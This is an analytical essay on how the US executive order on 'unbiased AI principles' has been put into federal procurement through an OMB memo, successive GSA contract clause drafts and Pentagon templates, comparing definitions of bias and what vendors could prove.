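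Truth-seeking is a standard of accuracy. Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", with no exception for honest mistakes. This is stricter than a test for statistical bias in one respect, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Models must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A chatbot that in 2020 treated the laboratory origin of COVID-19 as disproved would have failed this requirement.

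The principle of ideological neutrality consists of two sentences, one about models and one about developers. Models must be neutral tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in what a model writes. There are exceptions for judgments that the user has requested and for those that are "readily accessible" to the user. The main phrases in the two principles use different definitions of bias:

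| Phrase in the order | Kind of bias it concerns | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "truthful" | Error against a true value | No |
| "acknowledge uncertainty" | False certainty about the evidence | No |
| "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Unspecified: it could mean equal treatment, absence of slant or equal approval | No |
| "manipulate responses" | Slanted content or wording, as in media bias | Probably, because manipulation is usually deliberate |
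| "intentionally encode" | A developer's political purpose | Yes |

The exemption for user-prompted judgments allows a model to write a speech against a carbon tax on request. The exemption for "readily accessible" judgments treats a disclosed bias like a newspaper's declared editorial line. The order also tells the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read alone, the sentence about developers would therefore let a company sell the government an openly partisan model. The sentence about models seems to forbid this even when the company discloses the partisanship, and the order doesn't explain which sentence prevails. It is also unclear what counts as "readily accessible". Anyone can read a long specification on a company's website, but an official who reads a two-paragraph summary written by the model will probably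 never see that specification.

The order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "intentionally", "partisan" or "ideological". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its training put DEI ahead of accuracy. This closely matches the Gemini episode, in which, by Google's account, the tuning was deliberate but the historical mistakes were not. Google therefore broke the rule only if "intentionally" applies to the tuning rather than the pictures. The White House evidently regards the episode as a violation, which suggests the broader reading, in which deliberate tuning is enough.

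The order's account of DEI also combines several kinds of bias. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, which is inaccuracy; discriminating by race or sex, which is unequal treatment; and manipulating how often a model depicts each race or sex, which can be inaccurate, depending on the request. It also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can incorporate a concept without endorsing it, as when it accurately summarises research on unconscious bias. The order forbids only manipulation in favour of such ideas, so an accurate summary should be allowed. But a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject, which would make the model less informative about a factual question.

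### What the budget office asks vendors for

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

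Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles. The memo doesn't require any of these to include a measurement of political bias, though model cards often report test scores.

Agencies that want more assurance can ask for further evidence. Some of it concerns intent, including system prompts, training steps that affect factual accuracy, content filters and any changes made to comply with foreign governments' rules. Agencies can also ask for evidence of effects, such as the results of a vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which shows whether a model treats two sides equally, whatever its developer intended. The memo therefore uses a fairness test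 of output to help enforce a rule about developers' intentions. The feedback requirement also relies on output, because users can see only what a model wrote, and one slanted answer can't show that anyone intended the slant.

The memo sets no pass mark, however, and vendors design the tests themselves. An agency that received a score as low as Llama 4's in Anthropic's paired-prompt test would have no rule for deciding whether it was a violation, and could not tell from the score whether the developer had intended the difference. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and mainly requires information. The Department of Energy (2026) reads it more strictly. In May it told its contracting staff that agencies "must enforce" the principles when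 they buy language models.

Penalties depend on how a vendor responds to a problem. Under the order, an agency that ends a contract for noncompliance can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model, but only after giving it a reasonable period to comply. Vought tells agencies to write contracts that support termination when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action". These terms partly deal with the developer who finds a lean and leaves it alone. Even if the lean was unintended, refusing to correct it is a choice, and an agency can prove a refusal much more easily than the original motive.

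The memo also allows for differences in use. It says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that agencies may want more documentation for public-facing models.

### The March and June drafts of a standard clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then published the first draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. The draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed both principles. It named DEI again and repeated the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but it left out the exemptions for judgments that the user had asked for or could readily see. A vendor with a declared editorial line could therefore have argued that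 it complied with the executive order, but not that it complied with the draft.

The same draft would have allowed the government to test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", without having to disclose the questions or the method. The government would thus have judged contractors by their systems' output, although their promise concerned intent.

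GSA published a second draft for comment on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), only the provisions on unbiased AI became stricter. Contractors would have had to ensure compliance, rather than make commercial efforts to ensure it. The draft dropped the reference to DEI, and it would have required the government to reveal its benchmarks if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

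The June draft also listed ways of embedding a partisan judgment, including "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and the documents a model retrieves (Venable, 2026). Jenner & Block think the list would make the ban harder to evade. It would also have made innocent conduct harder to distinguish from a violation, because every developer of a language model has to select training data. A developer who knowingly used left-leaning data, like the sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled, would have made a deliberate selection with a political effect, but not necessarily for a political reason.

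### Contractors' objections

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Many contractors objected that they would be held responsible for things they couldn't control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, wrote that its members often only operate a model and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's system behaves, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

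Nvidia had the opposite worry. It expected the clause to exclude free, open models whose publishers had no dealings with the government and never handled its data. The clause required contractors to pass its obligations on to their suppliers, which could have included these publishers, who could not have complied.

Other critics focused on the definition of bias. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to make clear that ordinary training-data decisions made in good faith were not violations, and to give contractors a fixed period to correct problems before losing a contract. The law firm Baker Botts had earlier pointed out that the March draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If companies test their models for bias between demographic groups, as some state laws increasingly require, the government might treat those tests as evidence of a forbidden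 ideology.

The objection about control is convincing against a duty to ensure neutrality, but weak against a narrower ban on intentional bias. A company that resells a model can truthfully promise that it added no partisan instructions, but it can't vouch for how another company chose billions of words of training text. Contractors have a commercial interest in lighter duties, so their comments call for some caution, but civil liberties groups that don't sell models made similar criticisms. EPIC and its partners called the principles technically infeasible and poorly defined, and warned that undefined standards of neutrality could make the models agencies buy less accurate and reliable.

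### The October clause

GSA issued the current version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that most references to "unbiased AI principles" have gone, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to give factual answers that prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The main changes were:

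| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it, with a ban on intentional partisan judgments | Ensure it, with a similar ban that lists methods | Ban removed |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | At any time, with benchmarks revealed if the government acts on bias | Right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
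| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the order |

The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product that has one as an important feature. It no longer applies when a contractor only uses one internally. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA could therefore change the wording again after another round of comments.

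The neutrality requirement still applies to federal purchasing because the executive order binds agencies. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) notes that contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they show how "unworkable" the requirement is, both technically and contractually.

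The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" sets a standard of effect, regardless of anyone's purpose. The word "unsolicited" partly serves the same function as the order's exemption for judgments that users prompt. If an official asks for the current carbon price and the model adds that the price is unjustly low, the comment is unsolicited, but the model can give the case against the price if the official asks for it.

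"Unsolicited ideological content" is an incomplete test for slant, though. An overview of the minimum wage that slants by omission may contain no ideological statement. The government could still call it "bias", which is listed separately among the things it may test for, but the quoted wording doesn't define that either. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the EFF, told Will that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and that people could understand "ideological" very differently.

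### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying models and ordered officials to establish benchmarks for it within 90 days. Dalton, a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called that timetable "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, objects that the strategy did not define the criterion.

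The department's guidance of 20 October relies on documents instead of a definition of objectivity. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with it. Staff use the first to choose which disclosures a purchase requires, the second lists what vendors must submit to show compliance, and the third supplies contract language. John Tenaglia, the official who issued them, wrote that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that offices may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

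This keeps the order's two principles at the centre of Pentagon contracts. GSA's clause, which took effect a day earlier, omits most of that language. A company selling the same model to the Army and to a civilian agency could therefore face a neutrality requirement in the Army contract and mainly a duty to make an effort in the civilian one. The Pentagon's requirements may also vary between purchases. An office buying a tool to sort maintenance records might ask for little beyond the minimum documents, while one buying a public chatbot could ask for the results of prompt pairs.

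### What a vendor could prove

To show that it complied with a ban on intentional bias, a vendor would have to prove that it had no such intent. It could hand over its system prompt, its instructions to the people who rated answers, and its reasons for filtering the training data. An order to favour one party in any of these would be strong evidence of a violation, but finding none would be weaker evidence of compliance, because a developer can pursue a political aim without writing it down. Measuring the model's political lean wouldn't settle the question either, because a model can acquire a lean from its data that nobody intended, and a company can try to create one and fail, as Arya's results suggest.

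The June draft's duty to ensure compliance would have required a vendor to prove that its model's output complied, but no finite test can guarantee every future answer. OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses are biased. Even if that rate held for a government system, a million responses could include nearly 100 biased ones. Under a strict reading of "ensure", each of those would be a breach, even if the contractor could show that they were rare.

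Reasonable efforts are the easiest thing for a vendor to prove. It could produce records showing that it tested the model with prompt pairs before release, compared factual answers with official statistics, investigated complaints and corrected the faults it found. The weakness of the October wording is that a company could do all this competently and still sell a model with a consistent political lean, without breaching its duty.

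A vendor can't prepare a defence against government test questions it hasn't seen. If a model scores 95% for even-handedness on its developer's prompts and 80% on the government's, it may have learned to do well on familiar questions, or the government's paired prompts may be badly matched, with a mild request on one side and an insulting one on the other. Only someone with both sets of prompts could tell which. Secrecy is useful because developers can train a model to pass a published test. An agency could keep that advantage by withholding the questions in current use while releasing its scoring rules and a sample of old questions.

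Proof matters even less if the government can suspend a model "at any time", as the October clause allows, because a contractor with excellent evidence of neutrality might have no chance to present it.

### A government that defines neutrality

Critics worry that a government with the power to define neutrality will define it in its own favour, and the executive order and its announcement give them some reason to. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump, announcing the order, said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. DEI is the only ideology the order names, and all three of its examples of misbehaving models concern complaints from the right. An auditor looking for slanted selection would mark down a chatbot that gave only such examples when asked for examples of political bias.

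Supporters of the order can reply that its rule is broader than its examples. The phrase "partisan or ideological judgments" covers a model built to favour Republicans as well as one built to favour Democrats. The budget office removed the reference to DEI, and GSA's October clause doesn't restore it. Supporters can also argue that the government, as a customer, may decide what to buy, and that an agency that wants neutral briefings has no more duty to buy a progressive chatbot than to subscribe to a progressive newspaper.

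The government's size as a customer weakens the last argument. A developer may change its main model to keep federal business, and members of the public would then get the altered version too, despite the government's hesitation, stated in the order, about regulating the private market.

The danger also exists under either party. An official in a Democratic administration used the Fairness Doctrine, a rule about balance, to harass right-wing broadcasters. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the October wording could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with a political agenda, though he thinks the shorter clause gives such an administration fewer opportunities. He seems right about the contractor's duties, since a requirement to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers is hard to turn into a demand for loyalty.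 The clause is less reassuring about the government's rights, because an agency can test for "other factors determined by the Government", and nothing in the wording that Will quotes requires it to choose factors that apply equally to both parties.

A paired test would help detect this kind of favouritism if auditors applied it to the government's benchmark as well as the model. They could write two answers to a question about school budgets, one with unrequested praise for diversity programmes and the other with unrequested praise for abolishing them. A benchmark that flags only the first as "unsolicited ideological content" is partisan by the standard of equal treatment, whether or not the officials who wrote it intended that. Auditors outside the agency would need access to the benchmark, or at least its grader, to run this test.
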